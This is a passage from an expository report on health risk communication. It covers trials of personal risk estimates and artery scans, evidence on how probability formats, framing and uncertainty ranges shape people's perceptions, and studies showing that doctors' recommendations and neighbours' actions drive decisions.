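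The Health Check patient who laughed at a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack thought the number was too high, but people more often think estimates of their cancer risk are too low. Bayne and colleagues cite interview studies in which people judge their risk by past experience and their own theories of what causes disease. The women in Woof and colleagues' study similarly judged their risk by the relatives and friends they had seen fall ill.

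People might also think that the calculator has missed something about them. In an experiment with 72 female students, researchers led some to believe that the calculation of their breast cancer risk included every factor they considered relevant, but this made no difference to how far they accepted the result. On average, the students put their risk at 56% before receiving the estimate and 28% two weeks after, which was still well above the estimates they had received. Bayne and colleagues compare this to Bayesian inference, in which new evidence shifts a belief without replacing it. Treating an estimate as one piece of evidence among several is reasonable, given how much competent calculators disagree about individuals.

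However, people's initial beliefs about their risk can be very wrong. In *A randomised controlled trial of the effect of providing online risk information*, Masson, Mills and colleagues (2020) asked 1,018 British adults, half of them aged 30 to 40, how likely they were to develop one of five common preventable cancers within ten years. The median answer was 25%, but the median calculated risk was 0.83%.

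This kind of disbelief doesn't explain why people fail to act, because someone who thinks her risk is 25% has more reason to change her habits than someone who accepts an estimate of 0.83%. For most people in Masson and colleagues' trial, the estimate was good news, and a person who believed it might reasonably have relaxed. Believing an estimate doesn't guarantee action either, as the large diabetes trial mentioned earlier showed.

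### From intention to behaviour

All participants in Masson and colleagues' trial received advice on smoking, weight, alcohol, diet and exercise. Three groups also saw their calculated risk, shown as a bar chart, an icon array or a scale with verbal labels. Immediately afterwards, these groups had somewhat stronger intentions to eat more fruit and vegetables and less processed meat. Three months later, their lifestyles had improved no more than those of the group that received only advice.

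Interventions often change people's intentions more than their behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites a meta-analysis of 47 experiments on various behaviours, in which raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations raised behaviour by 0.36, about half as much. In a later meta-analysis of physical activity alone, a rise of 0.45 in intentions led to a rise of 0.15 in behaviour, about a third as much. In Masson and colleagues' trial, the effect on intentions to eat fruit and vegetables was roughly 0.2 standard deviations. An effect on behaviour half that large would be too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

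People respond when a message makes them feel more at risk. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) is a meta-analysis of experiments that increased people's sense of risk, including how severe they thought the harm would be and how they felt about it. French and colleagues cite its average effect on later behaviour as 0.23 standard deviations, across 93 studies. But personal risk numbers often don't increase people's sense of risk. In the polygenic trials, people who received their scores thought their risk was no higher, on average, than people who didn't.

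The effect on behaviour was about twice as large, at 0.45, when experiments also strengthened both response efficacy, the belief that an action will reduce the risk, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A man who learns that he is likely to get heart disease, but doubts that walking will help or that he will keep it up, has gained little reason to walk. Only three of the 36 studies that French and colleagues examined listed raising self-efficacy as an aim, and only one listed raising response efficacy.

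French and colleagues also argue that people who fail to change are usually motivated enough but lack the skills to manage their own behaviour, such as planning and keeping a record of what they do. Almost none of the 36 studies taught these skills. Two helped people plan for relapses, and one prompted them to monitor their behaviour.

Habit also keeps people from acting on risk estimates. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a British trial at stop-smoking services in which some people received an estimate of their lung cancer risk. The estimate made no difference to whether the 297 current smokers quit. Among the 216 people who had recently quit, those given an estimate had 1.91 times the odds of still not smoking six months later. The confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 3.55, so this result could easily be due to chance, but a warning could plausibly be better at helping people maintain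 a change than start one.

Some people may also have judged that the change wasn't worth the trouble. The typical participant in Masson and colleagues' trial had a calculated risk about 1.2 times that of a similar person with a recommended lifestyle. Adopting all of the recommended habits would therefore have cut a ten-year risk of 0.83% by roughly 0.15 percentage points. By the cost-loss rule, that is a weak reason to adopt them, although they also protect against other diseases.

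### Pictures of people's own arteries

The main opposing evidence comes from VIPVIZA, a trial with 3,532 participants in Västerbotten, a county in northern Sweden. The county invites residents for a heart check and a talk with a nurse at ages 40, 50 and 60. VIPVIZA added an ultrasound scan of the neck arteries to look for early build-up of fatty deposits, which can lead to heart attacks and strokes. All participants had the scan, and about half, chosen at random, received their results.

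Participants received their results by post as pictures instead of percentages. A green-to-red gauge showed the person's "vascular age", from at least ten years younger than their real age to at least ten years older. A red or green dot for each side of the neck showed whether it had a plaque, or fatty deposit. They also received written information that the disease can slow or reverse. A nurse telephoned two to four weeks later to answer questions and talk about lifestyle, and participants received the pictures again after six months. Their doctors received the same pictures, with a note that plaques indicate a very high risk. The control group and their doctors heard nothing about the scans for three years.

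Norberg, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial*, report that calculated heart risk was significantly lower in the picture group after one year and after three. They attribute a large part of the effect to statins. Sjölander, Carlberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prescription of Lipid-Lowering and Antihypertensive Drugs Following Pictorial Information About Subclinical Atherosclerosis*, followed the participants who were not already on a cholesterol drug. Over the next 15 months, doctors prescribed one to 16.8% of the picture group and 5.0% of the control group. The figures were about 29% and 6% among people with plaques, and about 9% and 4% among people without. New prescriptions for blood pressure drugs hardly differed (10.8% and 10.5%). Doctors could already measure blood pressure in both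 groups, which may be why the pictures made little difference there.

People's habits changed much less than their prescriptions. In *Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations*, Wennstig, Själander and colleagues (2026) scored each participant's smoking, diet, drinking and physical activity on a combined scale from 4 to 12. After three years, 40.7% of the picture group had improved their score, compared with 35.8% of the control group, or about one extra person in 20. The odds ratio for a healthier score was 1.20 (interval 1.01 to 1.42). The scores came from questionnaires, and the participants knew whether they had received the pictures. The analysis covers only 1,817 of the 3,532 people, mainly because the researchers omitted the diet questionnaire for roughly the first year of the three-year visits. Wennstig and colleagues call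 the effect modest and "borderline clinically relevant".

At six years, the two groups' risk scores no longer differed significantly. By then the control group had also seen pictures of their arteries, because the trial's ethical approval required the researchers to give everyone their scan results at three years. The six-year comparison is therefore between people who first saw the pictures six years earlier and people who first saw them about three years earlier, so the lack of a significant difference does not necessarily mean the effect had worn off.

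Norberg and colleagues conclude that the control group caught up. The cholesterol results support this, since cholesterol fell more steeply in the control group after they received their pictures, until the two groups were level. The overall risk scores are less clear. They rose in both groups as people aged, and the gap between the groups barely changed after the third year, with the original picture group still slightly lower. A quarter of the participants had also dropped out. Nobody can calculate the effect at six years, because by then both groups had received the pictures.

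### How much did the pictures matter?

VIPVIZA compared a whole package with ordinary care, so we can't tell from it what the pictures contributed. People who received the pictures also got written advice, a call from a nurse and reminders, and their doctors had the same results. Wennstig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts were responsible.

The pictures also gave new information. A woman and her doctor learned from a red dot that she had a plaque, which neither would otherwise have known. A plain sentence saying so might have led to just as many prescriptions. To isolate the effect of pictures, researchers would have to give everyone their scan results, some in pictures and others in words or numbers, and separately vary whether the doctor received a copy.

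Wennstig and colleagues compare VIPVIZA with other trials that used scans, and these give pictures limited support:

- Middle-aged smokers who saw pictures of their plaques and had a seven-minute talk were not significantly more likely to quit within six months.
- A trial called TANSNIP-PESA gave everyone written scan results, and gave half of them 12 motivational interviews and an activity tracker as well. A combined measure of habits, weight and blood pressure was better in that half after one year but not after three.
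- In CAUGHT-CAD, 449 people with a family history of heart disease took part. Half of them saw images of calcium in their heart arteries, talked to a nurse and received statins from the researchers. Their calculated risk was lower after a year but their habits were the same. By the third year they were more active, with no change in diet or smoking.
- PreventiPlaque used a phone app with daily reminders and updated pictures of people's plaques. Calculated risk fell, but people reported no more physical activity.

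Wennstig and colleagues suggest that TANSNIP-PESA's effect faded because its participants had no pictures. That is possible, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to tell. In both CAUGHT-CAD and PreventiPlaque, calculated risk improved before there was any sign that people were more active, and in CAUGHT-CAD the researchers had supplied the statins.

Smoking studies raise the further possibility that people respond to evidence of damage they already have. French and colleagues report that smokers who took a breathing test and learned their "lung age" were 2.12 times as likely to quit (interval 1.24 to 3.62). The same kind of test without a lung age had no clear effect. A lung age is a number, so a picture can't be essential, but it describes the current state of a person's lungs, not their chance of disease in ten years. Evidence on scans and smoking is mixed. One review pooled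 three trials and found that feedback from scans nearly tripled the odds of quitting, while another found a significant effect in only one of seven studies.

### Were the trials too small, too short or too reassuring?

Many of the single trials that found no effect of personal risk estimates were too small to detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group, but the six trials of genetic estimates and physical activity had only 1,704 people in total. Pooling trials gives precise enough results to rule out larger benefits for some outcomes. The interval for physical activity excludes any average benefit above 0.08 standard deviations, and the interval for cancer screening in Usher-Smith and colleagues' review excludes a rise of more than about 3%. For smoking and statin use, the intervals are still wide enough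 to include an effect that would matter.

Short follow-up is a weaker objection. Some of the diet trials lasted only a month or two, but of the ten cancer risk trials that measured behaviours, five followed people for a year or more and three for six months. The effects also seem to shrink over time. Of the reviews that French and colleagues compared, two found that genetic results led more smokers to quit in the first six months, and none found an effect after that. VIPVIZA's effect lasted three years, but its participants kept receiving letters, and people can renew a statin prescription without renewed motivation. Trials would need to run much longer to show whether people avoided disease.

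The objection that many participants received reassuring results is harder to answer. *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study* describes 2,083 Japanese workers who volunteered to learn their polygenic risk of stroke. Only 57 (2.7%) were in the highest category, with more than twice the reference risk, while 43% were below the reference level. If people in the highest category responded strongly, raising their physical activity by half a standard deviation, and nobody else changed, the average across all recipients would rise by little more than 0.01 standard deviations, which no trial of this kind could detect.

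Comparing people given high-risk results with people given low-risk results avoids this dilution. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* includes six such comparisons. Smokers told that they carried a risky gene variant had 1.26 times the odds of quitting compared with smokers told that they didn't, but the difference wasn't significant (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.97). The difference for diet, 0.18 standard deviations, wasn't significant either. The only significant result came from a trial of 162 people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, in which those told that they had the main risk variant were more likely to report changing their medicines or vitamins. *Impact of a Genetic Risk Score for Coronary Artery Disease* describes a pilot trial that found no overall effect. It reports modest benefits for weight and physical activity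 among people with high scores, but warns that with so many comparisons, these results could be due to chance.

These results don't rule out a response among people at high risk, though any change in their daily habits is probably modest. Studies of families with breast, ovarian or bowel cancer have found larger responses, with people who learn that they carry a high-risk mutation more often having screening or preventive surgery. Those studies weren't randomised, and people who seek such a test may already be prepared to act on the result. Carriers also face far higher risks than most polygenic scores reveal, and surgery doesn't have to be kept up as a diet does.

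## How the format of a probability affects understanding and choice

Suppose 5 in 100 people who take a certain tablet get migraines over a year, compared with 4 in 100 similar people who don't. A leaflet could say that 5% of users get migraines, that 1 in 20 do, that 95% don't, that migraines are a "common" side effect, or that the tablet raises the risk by 25%. All of these describe the same risk, if "common" is used as European regulators defined it, but people react to them differently.

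In a project called Making Numbers Meaningful, American researchers reviewed experiments that compared ways of presenting health probabilities to patients or the public. They found 316 papers, dating up to 2020, and divided each into findings. A finding is the effect of one change of format on one outcome, such as recall, worry or willingness to act. A panel scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and the researchers call evidence strong when credible findings largely agree. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers reactions to single probabilities. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers reactions to the difference between two probabilities. The table applies their results to the migraine risk.

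| Format | The same risk | Typical reaction, compared with "5%" or "5 in 100" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 5 in 100 | Seems as large as 5% | Strong |
| 1 in X | 1 in 20 | Seems larger | Strong |
| Icon array | 100 figures, 5 of them coloured | Seems smaller | Strong |
| Affected people only | 5 coloured figures | Seems larger | Strong |
| Word | "Common" | Seems larger | Strong |
| Gain frame | 95% don't get migraines | Seems smaller | Moderate |
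| Relative change | 25% higher than without the tablet | The tablet's effect seems larger | Strong |
| Baseline plus increase | 4 in 100 anyway, and 1 more with the tablet | Less worrying than "5 in 100 against 4 in 100" | Moderate |

Some of these grades look too high. Icon arrays made a risk seem smaller than numbers did in some comparisons, but about as many found no difference. Such mixed results would normally count as moderate evidence under the reviewers' own rules. The strong grade for relative changes is based on two findings.

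### Perceptions, intentions and behaviour

The evidence that formats change how large a risk seems is far stronger than the evidence that they change what people do about it. Of the findings on single probabilities that Ancker and colleagues collected, 282 concern how large or worrying a risk seemed, and only 67 concern intentions or behaviour, mostly from self-reports. Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of an effect on intentions for four changes: using words instead of numbers, using "1 in X", switching between gains and losses, and adding anecdotes about people who had a side effect or benefited from a treatment. (Their abstract lists only the last three, but their detailed results also rate the evidence on words as strong.)

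People's perceptions may still affect their behaviour. Few of the researchers measured behaviour, and many recorded only short-term reactions. One who measured it found that people reported more condom use after seeing the risk of disease as an icon array than after reading it as a number. But four of the other five comparisons of numbers with graphics showed no difference in what people intended or did.

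There is more evidence on intentions when people compare two probabilities, such as the risk with and without a drug. Benda and colleagues conclude from 94 findings on intentions or behaviour that presenting a change in relative terms affects intentions more than presenting it in absolute terms. Pictures that show only the affected people, anecdotes and information about what others chose also affect intentions. Changes in intentions often lead to smaller changes in behaviour, though.

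### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

For a single risk, it seems to matter little whether people read 5% or 5 in 100. Ancker and colleagues list five comparisons that changed only the format, and none found a difference in how large the risk seemed. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues mention some experiments in which risks seemed larger as frequencies than as the equivalent percentages, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. Their paper, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, part of the 2021 update to the international standards for decision aids, still accepts either format.

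Risk percentages are better without extra decimal places. In a large experiment with an online cancer risk calculator, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. They also trusted percentages less when they had two or more decimal places.

In 16 of the 22 findings on the "1 in X" format, a risk seemed larger when written that way, for example as "1 in 20" instead of 5%. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent. Perhaps "1 in 20" makes it easier to picture the one person affected, but the reviews don't establish the cause. The Health Check patient who laughed at a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack had heard it in this format, the numerical one that usually makes a risk seem largest. The format can also make comparisons awkward, because 1 in 20 is a larger risk than 1 in 25 although 25 is the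 larger number. In two experiments, people were better at picking the larger of two risks when both were out of the same total, but two others found no advantage. Bonner and colleagues advise against using "1 in X" in decision aids.

The format of a probability seems to have little effect on trust. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment that presented risks from 0.01% to 20% in several formats. The format made no significant difference to how much people trusted the information or its producers, but they trusted the information slightly less when it gave a risk of 20% than when it gave 0.01%.

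### Absolute and relative changes

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) describes how letters to doctors and news reports in Britain warned in 1995 that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was about 0.014 percentage points, or one extra case for every 7,000 or so women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The format may well have changed many women's behaviour, but they were also reacting to a medical warning and to news coverage, so we can't tell how many would have kept taking the pill if they had read "1 in 7,000".

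People who heard only that the risk had risen by 100% could not tell how small it was to begin with. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) note in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that absolute probabilities help people do basic calculations about risk more accurately, while relative changes have more influence on their intentions.

An absolute change can also be presented either as two totals or as the risk without the drug followed by the increase. In two experiments, people worried less about a side effect when they saw the second form. For the tablet, a writer could say that 4 in 100 people get migraines without it and that it adds 1 more. Besides being less alarming, this wording lets readers see how many migraines the tablet causes without having to subtract. Bonner and colleagues recommend doing arithmetic for readers wherever possible.

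### Gains and losses

In a well-known problem, 600 people are in danger of dying. Option A saves 200 of them for certain. Option B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. People lean towards A when the options are described by how many people are saved. They lean towards B when the options are described by how many die, with 400 deaths under A and a one-third chance of no deaths under B. In their review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) rate the evidence for this pattern as moderate. Two experiments found it, and two weaker ones with more complicated designs had inconsistent results.

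Framing also changes how large a single probability seems, most clearly for good outcomes. In all 11 findings on good outcomes, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. In four of the eight findings on bad outcomes, people thought the harm more likely when they read the chance of suffering it than when they read the chance of avoiding it. The other four showed no difference.

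People say they are more likely to choose a therapy if they read that 90% of patients survive than if they read that 10% die. They are also more likely to choose one if they read that 90% have no side effects than if they read that 10% have them. However, in one experiment, describing a vaccine's success rate positively made success seem more likely but had no effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated.

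Readers don't seem to prefer either kind of frame, so they probably won't notice when one influences them. The obvious remedy is to give both numbers, for example, that 5 in 100 people get migraines and 95 don't.

### Icon arrays

An icon array shows both the people affected and the people unaffected in one picture. For the migraine risk, it would show 100 figures, 5 of them coloured. If a designer draws only the 5 coloured figures, people tend to think the risk is larger, and one experiment found that they also remember it less well. In two other experiments, adding such a picture to a number made people worse at answering questions about the probability.

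The design of an icon array affects how well people understand a risk more than how large they think it is. People remember a risk better when the icons are human figures than when they are blocks, but the risk seems equally large either way. People can more easily tell which of two arrays shows the higher risk when the coloured figures are grouped together than when they are scattered at random. However, scattering the figures may better convey that nobody knows who will be affected.

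Adding a full icon array to "5 in 100" doesn't usually change how large or worrying the risk seems. With "1 in X", which makes the risk seem larger, adding the array seems to partly correct that impression. It is unclear whether the array helps people remember the number. In two experiments, people who saw it remembered the number better or could answer more questions. Two others found no difference, and one found worse recall.

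A bar chart makes a single risk seem larger than an icon array does, though people tend to prefer bar charts for comparing two risks. People do calculations best with a bar chart labeled with the numbers. Animated or interactive graphics have shown no clear benefit, and in one experiment people were worse at identifying the safest therapy after drawing the probabilities themselves than after looking at an ordinary icon array with numbers.

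### Words and numbers

In 1998 the European Commission suggested that drug leaflets call a side effect "very common" if it affects at least 10% of users, "common" from 1% to 10%, "uncommon" from 0.1% to 1%, "rare" from 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" below that. Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials in which people read leaflets with either these words or numbers. On average, those who read "common" estimated a risk about 35 percentage points higher than those who read the number. For "rare", the gap was about 10 points. People who read words were also less willing to take the drug, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for common side effects and 0.4 points for rare ones.

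All but one of the trials used imaginary prescriptions, and people answered immediately after reading, but real patients make similar mistakes. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins. On average, they put the chance of a side effect at 34.2% when it was described as "common" and at 8.1% when they read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Even after reading a number, only 9% to 50% of people gave the correct probability in the trials that reported this.

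The regulators' definitions partly explain these results, since few people would ordinarily call something "common" if it happened to 2% of those who tried it. Other words may not work much better, and it's hard to think of one that would reliably convey 1 in 10,000. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which people took "rarely" to mean 7.5% on average and "almost never" to mean 9.9%.

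People also disagree about what a probability word means. Researchers have studied this since at least 1967, when Lichtenstein and Newman asked 188 men to put numbers on phrases such as "quite likely". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* collects 33 such studies. Büchter and colleagues also found that individuals' answers varied widely in their trials. This matters even if the average interpretation is accurate. Suppose two people read in a leaflet that migraine is a "common" side effect of a tablet, and both would refuse the tablet if the risk were above 25%. If one takes "common" to mean 10% and the other takes it to mean 40%, they'll make opposite choices. Intelligence agencies and language models also use probability words, so their readers face the same problem.

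### Should a word go with the number?

When a probability is given as both a word and a number, the number limits what the word can mean, and the word helps people who don't know how to interpret the number. People generally prefer numbers, alone or with words, to words alone. In one experiment, they were better at telling different risks apart when a frequency accompanied the word.

The evidence for adding a word to a number is less encouraging. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* reports two studies in which people expected more side effects from words alone than from words and numbers together. Of two studies that compared the combination with numbers alone, one had mixed results and the other found no difference. Büchter and colleagues saw signs in one trial that the word weakened the benefit of the number, but they looked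 for this only after seeing the data. Bonner and colleagues warn that combinations may lead people to overestimate risks.

There is a strong case for adding a number to a word, but whether to add a word to a number depends on the word. In "common (5 in 100)", the word adds a misleading impression to a clear figure. A word like "high" shows how the figure compares with some standard. The woman who was reassured by her heart risk score of 20.8% lacked this information.

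### Very small probabilities

A risk of 1 in 10,000 is ten times as large as a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the two can feel much the same. Both have a numerator of 1, and people may pay more attention to the numerator than to the denominator, a habit known as denominator neglect. Ancker and colleagues cite a classic pair of experiments that found this effect, but later studies of denominators have had inconsistent results. Experience does little to teach people the difference, because most people who run either risk never suffer the harm. Treating the two alike can also be sensible, since someone who acts only on risks of at least 1 in 1,000 should ignore both.

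When the difference between two risks matters, a common denominator makes it visible, as with 10 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. People also calculate better with frequencies when the denominators match. But a very small risk needs a large denominator, and people understand and remember small denominators, such as 100, more easily. Percentages don't solve this problem, since some people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000.

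Comparisons with familiar risks have had mixed results. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which a "risk ladder", a scale that shows a risk alongside more familiar ones such as smoking, helped less numerate people tell risk levels apart. But in another study, familiar comparisons didn't help women distinguish between very low risks of chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy. A communicator can also make almost any risk look trivial or alarming by choosing what to compare it with.

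For a risk that people run repeatedly, the total over a longer period is often more useful. Suppose someone cycles to work by a route with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury each day, and there is a slower route with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Over ten years of daily cycling, they would face the risk 3,650 times. If the chance is the same every day and the days are independent, then

- on the faster route, the chance of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%;
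- on the slower route, it is 1 − 0.99999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3.6%.

Most people can see the difference between a probability of 31 in 100 and one of 4 in 100. A probability that covers the longer period suits someone choosing a regular route, but would mislead someone borrowing a bicycle for one day.

The period over which a risk is stated can also make it seem larger or smaller. In one experiment, a lifetime risk of heart disease seemed much larger than a ten-year risk, presumably because the number was larger. In another, people found a harm less threatening and were less inclined to act when they were also told that it would occur about once every 3,500 years.

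### Uncertainty about the estimate

A single figure such as 5% does not show how uncertain the estimate is. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the number itself, and a range such as "between 3% and 8%" can express it. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the number, and usually needs a statement such as Cochrane's rating of "low quality" for the trials of screening estimates.

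A numerical range doesn't replace a statement about the quality of the evidence behind it. If Spiegelhalter's covered coin came from someone who might be a trickster, it could have two heads, and a narrow range around a half would not convey that doubt. Similarly, a very large but badly biased study can produce a narrow range that misses the true value.

Scientists and officials often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000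 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

People who saw the range recognised that the number was uncertain, but their trust in it was not significantly lower than that of people who saw the estimate alone (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. A second experiment replicated the results for trust in the number, but the vague caveat didn't significantly reduce trust in the writers. Across the experiments, people's existing beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

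The vague caveat gave people less information than the range, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. Readers told only that a figure could be higher or lower may imagine that it could be far off, and people did see more uncertainty in the caveat than in the range. If they did imagine this, it was reasonable for them to trust the number less.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range from 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague caveat. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A second study of 2,309 people in Britain found similarly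 small effects for both current and projected COVID-19 deaths. From the two studies, Kerr and colleagues conclude that vague caveats can reduce trust in both the number and its source.

In some studies, however, ranges did reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which only wide ranges made an estimate less credible. In their review, they judge the evidence on ranges and trust in personal health risks to be insufficient.

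Ranges may be a bigger problem for understanding than for trust. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. People noticed the range but apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide. Bonner and colleagues recommend caution about giving ranges to patients, partly because people find them unpleasant and hard to understand. These findings don't contradict the trust experiments, which measured something else, but they mean that a range often needs explaining.

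One way to explain a range of risk estimates is to compare it with a decision threshold, the probability above which a person should act. If a risk is between 10% and 34%, someone with a threshold of 5% should take the precaution wherever in the range the true figure lies. Someone with a threshold of 20% has a reason to look for better information first, if it is easy to get. In the first case, a communicator could say, "Even at the low end of the range, most doctors would recommend treatment."

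### When a format informs and when it steers

Ancker and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for how large a probability ought to seem. If 5% seems smaller in an icon array than as a bare number, the risk itself can't tell us which impression is right. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best overall, but that some serve particular goals better than others. Someone who wants to get people vaccinated might therefore choose a different format from someone who wants them to make up their own minds, even if both read the same evidence.

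The advice for people who want to inform is fairly settled. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared the project's 1,119 findings with 35 recommendations from the 2021 decision aid standards. It found strong support for using icon arrays that show the whole group, keeping denominators the same, and avoiding probability words, the "1 in X" format and relative risks. The evidence was weaker for putting numbers in context and adding labels such as "high". None of the findings contradicted the recommendations.

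One practical test for steering is to restate the number and see whether the decision changes. If people would accept the tablet after reading that 95% of users don't get migraines, but refuse it after reading that 5% do, their decision depends on the wording. Using different formats for benefits and harms makes this worse. A doctor could tell Barbara that a statin would cut her risk of heart disease by 22% and that only 1 extra person in 100 would have a side effect. Even if both statements were true, the benefit would look too large relative to the harm. In the same format, the comparison would be 4 fewer people in 100 with heart disease against 1 more with the side effect. A company can steer its customers this way even if its estimates are calibrated.

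Labels such as "high" and "abnormal" can give people information they need, but they also reflect somebody else's decision threshold. Calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changes people's perceptions and intentions more than the number alone does. Comparisons with the average have a similar effect. In one study, women who were told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose treatment than women who were told that the same risk was below average. A label is more informative if it comes with its threshold, for example "high, meaning above the level at which doctors usually offer a statin". A patient who minds taking tablets more than most people can then disregard the label.

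Perhaps the best measure of whether a format informs people is whether it helps them respond differently to different risks. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated probabilities of 20% and 33% differently when shown icon arrays, but equivalently when shown frequencies. A format that only makes every risk seem larger will persuade more people to take precautions, including people for whom they aren't worthwhile. Yet of the roughly 465 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected on reactions to single probabilities, only 14 concerned telling probabilities apart, and none of the evidence was better than weak.

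## Why people follow trusted people over numbers

Men with early prostate cancer face a choice that probabilities alone can't settle. Surgery or radiation ("active treatment") may cure the cancer but can cause impotence and incontinence. Active surveillance, which means regular tests instead of immediate treatment, avoids these side effects but leaves the man living with an untreated cancer. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues studied 257 men facing this choice at four US veterans' hospitals in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (2017). All had received a booklet comparing the benefits and side effects of the options.

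Before each man saw a urologist, the researchers asked which treatments he thought he might have, how much sex mattered to him and how anxious he was about prostate cancer. They then recorded the appointment, scored which option the urologist favoured, and looked up the man's treatment in his medical records. They had all of this information for 211 men.

| What the urologist favoured | Men | Had active treatment |
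|---|---|---|
| Active treatment | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neither | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The researchers first predicted the men's treatment from their age, hospital and cancer grade. Adding the men's earlier preferences, anxiety and interest in sex did not detectably improve the predictions, but adding the urologist's recommendation improved them a great deal.

The recommendations in turn depended on the man's age and his Gleason score, a grade of how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope. All the men scored 6 or 7, and 7 is more serious. Urologists recommended surveillance to only two of the 41 men who had preferred it beforehand. In 12% of appointments, the urologist asked how important sex was to the patient.

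The gap between 82% and 5% probably overstates the effect of the recommendations, because the same medical facts could have persuaded both doctor and patient. The men also stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and the diagnosis may have changed their minds.

Some better evidence comes from the trial in which Scherr and colleagues collected their recordings. In *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues (2021) randomly gave each man one of two booklets. One used plain language, patients' stories and frequencies out of 100; the other used percentages and more technical language. Just before the appointment, men with the plain booklet were more likely to be considering going without immediate treatment. Six months later, records showed that 46% of them were under surveillance, compared with 52% of the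 men with the technical booklet. That difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the plain booklet's effect lasted beyond the appointment. In more than a third of appointments, the urologist did not mention surveillance as an option.

*Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer* (2024), a study led by the urologist Christopher Saigal, measured preferences more thoroughly. Its 250 participants already had a diagnosis, and they used software that worked out how they weighed survival against quality of life and recovery time. The men fell into three groups with distinct priorities, but only the doctor's recommendation predicted who had active treatment.

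Patients can evidently be content with a recommendation that has little to do with what they said they wanted. The men in Fagerlin and colleagues' trial rated their urologists' communication as good, but the recordings show that preferences seldom guided those urologists' plans. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports that the men in that study were highly satisfied, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their doctors had taken their preferences into account in ways the software couldn't measure.

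### Evacuation orders and neighbours

When a hurricane approaches, households may have official warnings and their neighbours' behaviour to go on as well as a forecast. *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricanes and 11 of how they expected to respond to hypothetical ones. Official warnings and other people's behaviour had consistent effects on evacuation, as did living in a mobile home or a risk area, seeing storm conditions, and expecting severe personal harm. Demographic characteristics mattered less.

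Huang (2014), *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, contains an earlier version of the analysis, with 46 studies. The table gives some of that version's average correlations with leaving. "Official warning" covers everything from a hurricane watch to a mandatory evacuation order.

| Factor | Real hurricanes: studies (people) | Correlation, real hurricanes | Correlation, imaginary hurricanes |
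|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 (16,706) | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Seeing peers leave | 8 (3,729) | 0.32 | Not studied |
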